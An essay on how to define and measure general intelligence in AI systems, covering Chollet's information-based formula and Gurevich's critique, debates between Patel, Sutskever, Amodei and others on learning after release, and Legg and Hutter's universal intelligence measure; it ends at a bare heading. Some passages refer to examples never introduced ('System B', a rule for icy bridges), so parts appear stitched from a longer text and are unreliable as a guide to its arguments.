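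Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its average score over all the tasks in a chosen scope. To score one task, he multiplies the task's value, the skill the system reached, and how hard it was to get from the training situations to the evaluation situations, then divides by the sum of the system's priors and experience. A task can be taught through many sequences of training situations, which he calls curricula, so he averages the task's score over those.

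A system scores well if it becomes highly skilled at tasks with little prior knowledge and little data, and if its training did not reveal the solutions. A system that needs far more help to reach the same skill scores lower.

### Measuring information by the length of programs

To measure priors, experience and difficulty in a common unit, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, a concept from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols *s*, written *H(s)*, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million digits from fair coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

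Relative complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints one string when it receives another as input. The second edition of a textbook may be long, but a program that receives the first edition as input only has to contain the changes. If *s* is the second edition and *r* the first, *H(s | r)* is much smaller than *H(s)*. The difference measures how much information the first edition contains about the second.

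Chollet applies this to solutions. Let *S* be the shortest skill program that reaches the tester's skill threshold on the task. Let *M* be the state of the learning system before it is exposed to the task, and *R* the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations alone. He defines the three quantities as shares of the length of *S*.

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid M)}{H(S)}$$

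Here *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system's initial state already contains. *P* is 0 if that state contains nothing relevant, and close to 1 if it contains the solution.

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left( H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t) \right)$$

Experience, *E*, adds up over the steps of training. At step *t*, the system is in state *M_t* and receives data *d_t*. The bracketed term measures how much closer those data could bring the system to the solution. Data add nothing if they are irrelevant or repeat what the system has already learned. But if the system fails to learn from an example, the example counts again when it reappears, which penalizes slow learners.

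$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, M)}{H(S)}$$

Generalization difficulty, *GD*, is the share of the solution that is still missing given both the best training-time program and the system's initial state. If the program that works in training also works in evaluation, the difficulty is close to 0. Including *M* makes this the developer-aware version, because whatever the developers built into the system lowers the difficulty it gets credit for.

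The whole formula, with slightly simplified notation, is as follows.

$$I = \text{average over tasks of } \left( w \, \theta \sum_C p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right)$$

Here, *w* is the value of a task and *θ* is the skill threshold. *C* runs over only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, and *p_C* is the probability of each one. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

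### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two systems learn the same task and reach the same level of skill. To keep the arithmetic simple, the task's value and the skill are both 1, and each system has only one curriculum. The shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long.

Developers wrote most of the solution into the prepared system. It starts with 800 of the 1,000 bits, gets 100 more from training, and has to work out the remaining 100. The unprepared system starts with 200 bits and gets 300 from training, so it has to work out 500.

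| | Prepared system | Unprepared system |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Calculation | 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) | 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) |
| **Score** | **0.11** | **1.0** |

A task battery would give these systems the same score. Chollet's formula scores the unprepared system nine times as high, even though it needed three times as much training. Most of the gap comes from the numerator, which differs by a factor of 5, while the denominator differs by a factor of 1.8. So the formula mainly rewards going beyond what the developers and the training supplied, and using little data counts for less in this example than the phrase "learning efficiency" suggests.

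### Whether anyone can calculate it

No tester can fill in this table for a real system, because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. No program can return, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no program can even estimate that length to within a fixed margin of error for all strings. A tester can get an upper limit from the length of any program that prints the string, but no general method can determine how much shorter the shortest one is. For a model with billions of weights, even a useful upper limit on what the model already knows about a task would be hard to find.

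Gurevich's other objection concerns the choice of programming language. The shortest program for a string has different lengths in different languages. Mathematicians usually ignore this because the difference never exceeds a constant that depends only on the two languages, but that constant can greatly change a ratio. In his example, the numerator of Chollet's difficulty fraction is 1 in one language and the denominator is 100, so the task's difficulty is 1/100, nearly the lowest possible. In another language, every length is greater by a million, so the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1 and nearly the highest possible.

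The same change of programming language also affects the comparison between the two invented systems. If it adds a million bits to every length, the difficulty is close to 1 for both systems, so the factor of 5 disappears. The factor of 1.8 remains because the million bits cancel out of the subtractions in priors and experience. The unprepared system still comes first, but its lead falls from nine times to 1.8 times.

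A language this clumsy is an extreme case. The constant between two sensible languages is much smaller, and it hardly affects the ratio when the solution is very long. It could still distort the results for puzzles with short solutions, the kind testers like to use. Gurevich accepts that one could in principle fix a single language with as little built-in information as possible. He also points out that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism, and thinks the approach doesn't really depend on it. Algorithmic information theory can serve as motivation instead.

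Chollet has used it in much that way. In the 2019 essay he concedes that he has no measure of how difficult the generalization is in his own test, a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Other researchers have kept the idea without specifying how to measure its terms. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), for example, adopts his definition and notes that its terms can be quantified in different ways.

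Program length does have a rough practical use. *ARC-AGI-3* is a set of small interactive games, and its designers wanted every game to be new. They asked whether a single program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* instead measures difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, the tester held back. This measure is easy to calculate, but it works only for tasks that the tester has built out of rules.

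### Knowledge that lowers the score

If the unprepared system keeps what it learned and takes the same test again, its initial state already contains the solution, so its priors are close to 1 and the difficulty is close to 0. Its score for this task falls from 1.0 to nearly 0, although it performs just as well as before. Relevant knowledge lowers the score both by reducing the difficulty in the numerator and by increasing the priors in the denominator.

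Chollet accepts that a system that starts out able to handle the evaluation situations will score poorly, because it has nothing to adapt to. That is the right result for a measure of learning, but it doesn't fit well with how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". Most people would say that a professor who understands a subject thoroughly shows intelligence when she explains it. Chollet would also count her knowledge as evidence of intelligence, but only because she is human and must have learned it.

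Chen makes a related objection. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so if intelligence is learning efficiency, people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet's formula strengthens the objection, because adults also bring more knowledge to most tasks and the formula lowers their score for it. The conclusion is less absurd than Chen suggests, since psychologists think that fluid intelligence declines from some point in adulthood. But hardly anyone thinks that a six-year-old is more intelligent than her mother, and a definition that implied this would be far from the ordinary meaning of "intelligent".

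Another of Chen's objections doesn't apply to Chollet's version of the definition. Chen argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency would make AI systems far more intelligent than people, because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. That would be true if efficiency meant speed, but Chollet divides by the information the system received, so needing hundreds of thousands of relevant examples greatly lowers a system's score.

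Chollet's practical answer to the problem of knowledge is to choose tasks for which everybody starts with roughly the same amount. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a web page about the foundation's tests, explains that they rely only on core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire very early, such as the idea that the world contains separate objects. Questions in written English would put any person or machine that doesn't know English at a disadvantage. ARC Prize argues that if a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures how clever its developers were. When everybody starts with the same knowledge, the tester can leave it out of the calculation. People disagree about whether a language model trained on much of the internet can ever start with the same knowledge as a person.

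### Who chooses the tasks, their values and the threshold

The formula requires someone to choose a scope of tasks and assign a value to each task. Changing either may change how two systems rank. Chollet considers this dependence on scope and values unavoidable because he thinks that no system can be intelligent at everything and that a claim about intelligence makes sense only relative to a scope. He chooses the range of tasks that humans can learn.

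Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that this range deserves special status. They question whether humans are general and propose aiming instead for an intelligence that can learn to outperform people at anything important people do, and can also fill gaps in what people are able to do. They keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but not his use of humans as the standard. Under their proposal, somebody must still choose the tasks by deciding which are important. Chollet would probably reply that humans are the only clear example of general intelligence available for comparison, which is how ARC Prize defends its tests.

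The tester also has to choose a skill threshold, which partly answers Chen's example of the student who starts quickly and slows down after mastering 90% of the material. That student will look more efficient if the threshold is 80%, but the student who started slowly may overtake if it is 99%. Each comparison has a definite answer, though a tester who reports only one leaves out something a teacher would want to know.

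A more basic doubt is whether Chollet's definition captures what people mean by intelligence. Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who has his own theory of what he calls educability, about the definition. Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model and asked which real phenomenon it corresponds to. He thinks intelligence is too sprawling an idea for any model to match well, so anyone who proposes a model has to say what important thing it captures. Gurevich thinks Chollet has taken a good step towards a workable definition. He finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but he doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

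Chollet had largely conceded this in 2019. He wrote that many definitions of intelligence may be valid in different contexts, that his was not the "one true" definition and that he did not expect it to win broad agreement. He wanted it to be useful for research and for designing tests. This is a fair defence against the charge that he has misdescribed the everyday concept. But if the definition is a research tool, nobody can use it to prove that a broadly competent system lacks intelligence, only that the system lacks the quantity Chollet recommends measuring.

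### The cost of computing

Chollet's formula counts only the information a system uses, not the computation. Suppose a system receives three examples of a puzzle, generates every program up to a certain length, runs them all and keeps the shortest one that fits. It uses few priors and hardly any experience, so it could get an excellent score even if the search occupied a data centre for a month, which many people would hesitate to call efficient.

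In his 2019 essay, Chollet mentions this gap and lists other kinds of efficiency that could be added to the formula, including computing, time, energy and the risk a learner runs while learning. He left them out because he thought that efficiency with information would do most to advance research at the time. The omission became a practical matter within a few years. Pfister and Jud report that OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on Chollet's puzzles using computing that cost an estimated 346,000 US dollars. They attribute the score to trying huge numbers of combinations of operations, a method that works only when one can check a solution before submitting it.

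By Pfister and Jud's own definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds and the less knowledge it needs to do so. Efficiency here includes the use of computing resources. They don't say how to measure efficiency or how to weigh it against diversity and knowledge. Their definition avoids the technical objections to Chollet's formula partly because it doesn't include a formula.

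### Counting moves instead

The ARC Prize Foundation has since moved to a simpler measure, defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. These definitions make the human level the target, whereas the 2019 formula gave a score with no level that counted as success.

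The method of measurement has also changed. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computing and risk as resources that an intelligent system should conserve, then combines them all into action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game the first time it plays. The paper calls this an opinionated decision. The measure has clear advantages: moves can be counted for both people and machines, there is no need to find the shortest program, and a player who tries moves at random will use many of them.

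But the measure again leaves out computation. The rules count only moves that affect the game, and exclude reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model. A system could think for a week before each move and get the same score as one that answered at once. The calculation also no longer includes priors, so the measure is fair only if the designers have succeeded in making games for which nobody has useful special knowledge.

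*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing, but they can differ. Two players may work out the rules of a game after the same number of moves, and one may then find a shorter path to the goal. The difference in their total moves comes from planning. Chollet's formula would separate the two efficiencies, at least in theory, because it counts the information a learner receives against the learner's score and separately records what the learner does with that information.

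Both measures also leave out whether a system keeps a skill after the task ends. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they find in Chollet's puzzles, takes his "skill acquisition" to mean inferring a rule from the few examples within one task, and distinguishes this from continual learning. The 2019 formula doesn't require the skill to last, so a system could learn a hundred new tasks very efficiently and score high on each, even if it lost all those skills by the next day.

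## The case for learning after release

Some people would judge an AI system by what it learns after its developer releases it, because they think this kind of learning separates a general worker from a strong test-taker. A new bookkeeper starts with general skills. Over the next few months, she learns how the firm codes its travel expenses, remembers her manager's corrections and stops making the mistakes she made in her first week. Few employers would keep a worker who lost every new skill overnight.

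A system can learn quickly without retaining what it learns, or the reverse. Suppose one system masters a new tax form from three examples but loses the skill by the next morning, while another needs 300 examples but keeps the skill permanently. Chollet's formula ranks the first system higher. A firm that handles the form on 250 working days a year would have to give the first system 750 examples a year, but the second only 300 in total. A firm that handles the form twice a year would do better with the first system.

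### Patel's video editors

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a widely read version of the argument in a June essay on why he did not expect AGI soon. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show. They tidied up transcripts, picked out clips and co-wrote essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. Unlike a human editor who starts at that level, the models did not improve with practice, and he had no good way to help them improve.

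Patel thinks that rewriting a prompt for a model is much like improving a saxophone teacher's notes for students who each get only one attempt. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave at once, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and attempts Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone like this, however good the notes become, because a player has to blow, listen and adjust.

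He grants that models learn within a session. When he co-writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them, its later suggestions are good. The model loses that understanding of his style when the session ends. Some programs summarize a session so that the model can continue from the summary, but summaries leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary omitted the reason for the change.

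Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped then, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He later added an example in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist had told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task in the same laboratory would need another round of training. He argued that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every part of their job.

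He expected laboratories to release something called continual learning in 2026, and he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind since. According to StationLM, a website that covers podcasts, he said again in August 2026 that no student could write a text that would let the next one simply play the saxophone.

Much of this evidence is one man's experience of using models for his own editing work, and he graded the results himself. His grades have also gone up, and by February 2026 he thought that models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of finding clips. He was still hiring people for such work because he could not help the models get better at it, a problem that a higher starting score doesn't solve.

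The complaint may not be about intelligence. Patel wrote that people are useful mainly because they can build up context and learn from their failures, which he contrasted with "raw intelligence". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that many people count the speed of learning on the job as part of intelligence. He distinguishes intelligence over short feedback loops, which IQ tests measure, from intelligence over long ones. He thinks the two are closely correlated in people but that AI systems are relatively worse at the second. If he is right, a short test would predict a human applicant's first six months on the job better than an AI system's.

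### A student instead of a finished mind

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, does treat learning after release as a question about general intelligence. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to get it. He thinks the term AGI became popular as a reaction to narrow programs such as chess computers. Pretraining makes a model better at nearly everything at once, and he thinks this then encouraged people to imagine general intelligence as something a developer could finish before release.

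Sutskever would build something more like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. After its release, it would go through a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job rather than one that already knows how, and he agreed. Such a system might do badly on the Hendrycks battery when released but be a competent doctor a year later.

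In the same interview, Patel distinguished two problems that people often confuse. One is sample efficiency, or why models need so much more data than people do. The other is why it is so hard to teach a model what one wants. A senior researcher can teach a junior one by showing some code and talking about how she thinks, without devising a graded exercise for every step. Patel described the second problem as more like continual learning, but being easy to teach is different from remembering the lesson. A model could remember every correction for years and still need a thousand corrections to learn what a colleague learns from two. Sutskever's example is a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice because she can sense from the start how well she is driving. This mainly illustrates learning quickly without a teacher, rather than remembering.

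Sutskever believes that machines can learn this way because people do. He said he had ideas about the principle involved but could not discuss them freely, so he described a goal but hardly any method. He later clarified that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, although "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

### Streams of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't take it far beyond them. The best human data will run out, they say, and it doesn't include theorems or inventions that no one has come up with yet. They think future systems will learn mostly from data they generate themselves by acting and observing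 the results.

They want such a system to operate in what they call a stream, a single course of actions and observations that continues for years. Most language models have worked in short episodes of question and answer. A health assistant with a stream could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice as the trends became clear. It could also accept a poor result this week for a better one next year, while a system that aims only at a good answer now has no reason to make that trade. The reward would come from consequences such as the person's resting heart rate, rather than from an expert's judgment of the advice in advance, because an expert may reject a good idea that nobody has tried.

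Their main example of success supports only part of this. AlphaProof, a system that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then produced a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is learning from experience on a huge scale, but a laboratory can do it before release, and a proof checker gives clear feedback of a kind that a health assistant will seldom get. The result is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but it doesn't show whether a system can learn steadily over years in somebody's home.

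Silver and Sutton are also less strict than Patel about how the learning happens. In a footnote, they allow adaptation "by any means", including changes to a network's weights and adaptation in context. By their account, a system with fixed weights could learn from experience if it had a long enough input or a good enough memory.

Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously, according to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it always needs updating. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, "totally curable". Jessy Lin, a co-founder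 of the start-up Engram, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models are held back more by their understanding of new and changing contexts than by their raw intelligence. Sutton and Lin both have companies that depend on continual learning being an important and solvable problem.

### Reading instead of remembering

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has the opposite commercial interest, since his company sells models whose weights stay fixed between releases. He put the opposing case to Patel in a February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that training on a broad range of material already gives a model far wider knowledge than any person has, and that the model keeps the skills it learns in training. It can then learn more from its input. He described this in-context learning as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version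 of how people learn on the job. A model can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he was not sure and expected there might be gaps.

Amodei's best example is programming. An engineer who joins a company may need six months to understand its code, whereas a model can read the code at the start of a session. Amodei said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei argued that this supports his view, because if reading the code is enough, a model can get from its input everything a person would have learned on the job.

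Amodei and Patel can both be right. If all the context for a job is in writing, reading may replace months of experience. How many jobs are like that depends on the work as much as on AI. Asked about video editing, Amodei said a capable system would read the history of past edits, watch the earlier interviews, read viewers' comments and question the staff. Much of what an editor knows is probably available that way. But some of it may be a feel for timing that she has never put into words and couldn't if asked, and for that Patel's comparison with learning the saxophone is fair.

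Input length is a further difficulty. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of relevant text each working day, a million tokens would hold about 33 working days, and six months of work would need nearly four million. Patel pointed out that input lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but much more slowly afterwards, and that people find models get worse at using very long inputs. Amodei answered that both were engineering problems. A model may do badly on long inputs because its developer trained it on shorter ones, and storing a long input takes a lot of memory on expensive chips. Notes and retrieval reduce the memory needed because the model reads only what seems relevant, but the selection can leave out something important, as when the summary dropped the reason for Patel's improvement.

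Amodei argued that AI could get most of the way to very large economic effects without lasting learning, though he said Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He guessed, at about even odds, that within one to three years an AI editor would be as good as a human one after six months in the job. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job by 2032, so they disagree about what is necessary and, by a few years, about timing.

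### Frequent retraining

A developer could also update a model's weights every night to take in the day's corrections. In a reply to Patel, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* described a similar, gradual path in which developers add a round of training each week and later each day, drawing more and more of the data from real work. He called the early version janky and expected something more elegant to follow. He gave even odds that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028.

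Companies already sell a simple form of learning after release. Inc. Russia reports that customers of Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, connect a freely available model to their own applications. The platform collects data on how well the model performs and uses it to retrain the model automatically. Two customers, Harvey and Rogo, use it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts and valuing businesses. The founders compare an ordinary model to a brilliant graduate student in a first job, and say that the economy rewards people with thirty years' experience. Their complaint is close to Patel's, but they think they can sell a remedy now.

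Greenblatt thinks such training could come to resemble human learning. People at work mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjusting. A model could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models currently judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree that are shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he suspected that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a little reinforcement learning would have been enough, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

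If customers allow it, retraining can also give every copy of a model what one copy learned at one firm, an advantage no human workforce has. Patel expects this to make lasting learning enormously valuable once it works well, because a single model could in effect learn every job at once.

Patel is less impressed by teaching models the jobs beforehand. Laboratories pay for practice environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. But preparation can be useful even for a system that learns on the job. Medical schools admit quick learners and still teach them anatomy, because it would be wasteful for every hospital to teach it separately. Patel accepts something like this for common tools such as browsers. His stronger argument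 is that much of a job is specific to one company, or even to one week, so no list of skills drawn up in advance would cover it. Amodei answers that developers vary the practice, as they do in pretraining, so that the model will generalize to tasks outside it, and don't intend the environments to cover every skill. If the model does generalize, it could handle the biologist's slides with a few labelled examples in its input. The remaining question would be whether someone has to supply those examples again every day.

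### How to test for lasting learning

A tester can check whether a system learns after release by giving it related work with feedback over a long period and seeing whether its results improve. Improvement alone is weak evidence of learning, because the later work may be easier. In a hypothetical trial, an AI bookkeeper checks expense claims for twelve weeks, receives corrections each Friday and keeps its own notes.

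| Trial | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | 60 |
| Week 12 | 85 |
| Week 12 claims, new copy with no notes | 62 |
| Week 12 claims, same system with its notes deleted | 63 |
| Week 12 claims, new copy with the full record of claims and corrections in its input | 80 |
| New claims, after a month's pause | 84 |
| First week at a second firm | 70 |
| Payroll task, before the twelve weeks | 90 |
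| Payroll task, after the twelve weeks | 81 |

The system gained 25 points. About 2 of those came from easier claims, since a new copy scored 62 on the same claims. When the tester deletes the notes, nearly all the rest of the gain disappears, so the system had stored what it learned in the notes and hardly at all in the weights. A new copy that reads the full record does almost as well, as Amodei would expect. The remaining 5-point gap suggests that the system's notes were a little more useful than the raw record.

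The score after a month's pause measures delayed recall, the kind of task on which GPT-5 scored 0 in the Hendrycks battery. The system scored 70 at the second firm, compared with 60 when it started at the first, which suggests transfer. But the second firm's claims may be simpler, so a careful tester would also try a new copy of the system there. The drop in its payroll score is forgetting, or at least interference. If the weights have not changed, the system is probably applying its notes on expenses to payroll by mistake.

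Few people would run all nine trials, and leaving some out can make a result look like lasting learning when it isn't. A 2026 preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues is a useful case. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), they gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, 3,000 practice problems in mathematics and the graded answers. The model could edit its weights directly, test an edit up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. The baseline was the unedited model, which answered 57.2% of 490 unseen problems correctly.

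In the eight sessions reported for the main version of the experiment, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8%, another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody appears to have replicated the results independently.

The gains did come from changes to the model's weights, without notes or a longer input. But every session started from the original weights, so the model never built on an earlier edit. A test of continual learning would start the second session with the edited model and check how each edit affected the model's other skills.

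The Rio Times also describes an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from such a small change suggests that the small model may already have had much of the ability and that the edit helped bring it out, as practice examples might have done for System B. Either way, the small model did not teach itself, so a tester would have to credit any learning to the two models together.

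### The model or the whole system

An employer who wants to know how good an AI bookkeeper will be in six months should test it with its notes, its search tools and any retraining that comes with it, just as a human bookkeeper is judged with access to her files. This test fits the argument for learning on the job, which is about whether the work improves. Silver and Sutton accept any mechanism for that improvement. Patel objects to notes because he thinks they work badly, so he would have to reconsider if they worked well.

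This should apply only if the system writes its own notes. If an engineer reads the Friday corrections and adds a page of rules, the engineer has done the learning, as did the engineer who wrote the rule for icy bridges. The tester should also publish the system's score with its memory deleted. Researchers who want to improve the model need that score, as do customers who may later switch suppliers and leave the notes behind.

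If Patel is right, a system that relies on notes and long inputs will improve on such a test for a few weeks, then level off well below a person given the same feedback. It will do worst in work such as video editing, where much of the skill is hard to write down. Amodei would expect the gap to be small in most jobs and to close as inputs get longer.

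## What "general" could mean: the choice of tasks, weights and averages

Someone who claims that an AI system is generally intelligent, and not just good at a particular job such as bookkeeping, has to choose which tasks count, how much each one counts, and how to combine the results into one verdict. Suppose one model scores 90 in law and 30 in chemistry, and another scores 60 and 55. On a plain average, the first leads by 60 to 57.5. If chemistry counts double, the second leads by about 57 to 50. If only each model's lower score counts, the second leads by 55 to 30. Adding a third subject could reverse any of these results.

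People on both sides of the dispute over learning make these choices. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten components and weighted them equally. Chollet's formula requires a scope of tasks and a value for each task. Counting every possible problem equally, the obvious candidate for a neutral choice, makes all systems equally general.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert, later with William Macready, proved the No Free Lunch theorems. In the version about learning, a program sees some cases of a problem and has to predict the rest. If every way the unseen cases could turn out is equally likely, any two programs have the same average success. A similar result covers programs that search for the best of many options. Averaged over all ways of assigning values to the options, no search method beats any other, provided none checks the same option twice.

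For example, there are eight possible sequences of three symbols, each 0 or 1. A program that sees the first two symbols and predicts that the third will repeat the second is right on four of them. A program that predicts the third will differ from the second is also right on four, and a program that guesses at random is right on four on average. Seeing more of the sequence doesn't help, because every beginning is followed by 0 in as many sequences as it is followed by 1.

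The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely. Most would then have no pattern to learn, because almost all long sequences of 0s and 1s look random. But the problems people meet have regularities. For example, objects fall today as they fell yesterday, and a word usually keeps its meaning from one page to the next. A program that exploits such regularities can beat its rivals on most of these problems. The theorem shows that a learner's advantage depends on which problems are likely, not that general intelligence is impossible or that people learn no better than chance. A useful measure of generality therefore has to favour some problems over others.

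### A sum over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, favour simple problems. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express each part of that phrase mathematically. At each turn, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

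The reward replaces instructions, so a tester can use the same set-up for a program, a person or a dog. But the result can depend on when rewards are counted, because the agent that leads early may fall behind later, as with Chen's two students. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Any preference for early or late success is then part of the environment.

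An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results.

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *π* is the agent, and *μ* ranges over every environment of this kind that a computer program can describe. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K(μ)* is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

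Legg and Hutter couldn't have weighted all environments equally, since there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. If all continuations were equally likely, 58 would be as good an answer as 10, but the makers of intelligence tests mark it wrong.

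The simplest explanation can fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says yes. The thirteenth yes will get the player shot. An intelligent player says yes and dies, while one who misses the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter accept this result because they want to reward choices that succeed on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights need some defence, since they could express a belief that simple environments are more common or a decision to care more about them, and a critic can dispute either.

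The measure gives narrow systems low scores, as one would hope. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing in simpler environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation.

### A two-environment example

Suppose that only two environments exist. Each lasts ten rounds, and in each round the agent presses a left or a right button. In the first environment the left button pays 0.1 and the right button nothing. In the second it is the other way round. Suppose also that the shortest description of the first takes 2 bits and that of the second takes 3. The weights are then 1/4 and 1/8. (Real descriptions would be much longer.)

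| Agent | Reward where left pays (weight 1/4) | Reward where right pays (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Presses left, then switches if it gets nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3625 |

This has the form of a task battery, with two tasks, a weight for each and a sum. But the agent that adapts scores highest, because the same agent has to play both games and can find out which one it is in only by pressing a button. A perfect score would be 0.375, but no agent can reach it, because every agent has to make its first press before it receives any reward. An agent that tries the right-hand button first and then switches gets 0.35, slightly less than the one that starts with the simpler possibility.

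A broad battery can therefore test learning if the tasks don't come with explanations. Legg and Hutter say that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that solving it eventually by trying a vast number of answers may take little intelligence. They associate intelligence with how quickly an agent adapts. Their measure ignores how much computation an agent needs, which they treat as a separate question of efficiency. They remark that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

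An agent's score doesn't depend on where its adaptive behaviour comes from, however. The third agent in the table follows a rule that a programmer could write in two lines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this point for a form of the measure in which later rewards count for less. They show that a lookup table that copies the best possible agent for long enough can score arbitrarily close to the top. The lookup table would be absurdly large, because it would need an entry for every course that events might take. Chollet would count its contents as priors and mark the system down for them, but they don't lower its universal intelligence score.

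Like Chollet's formula, the sum is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large sample of randomly generated programs and weighting each result by the program's length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit and that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

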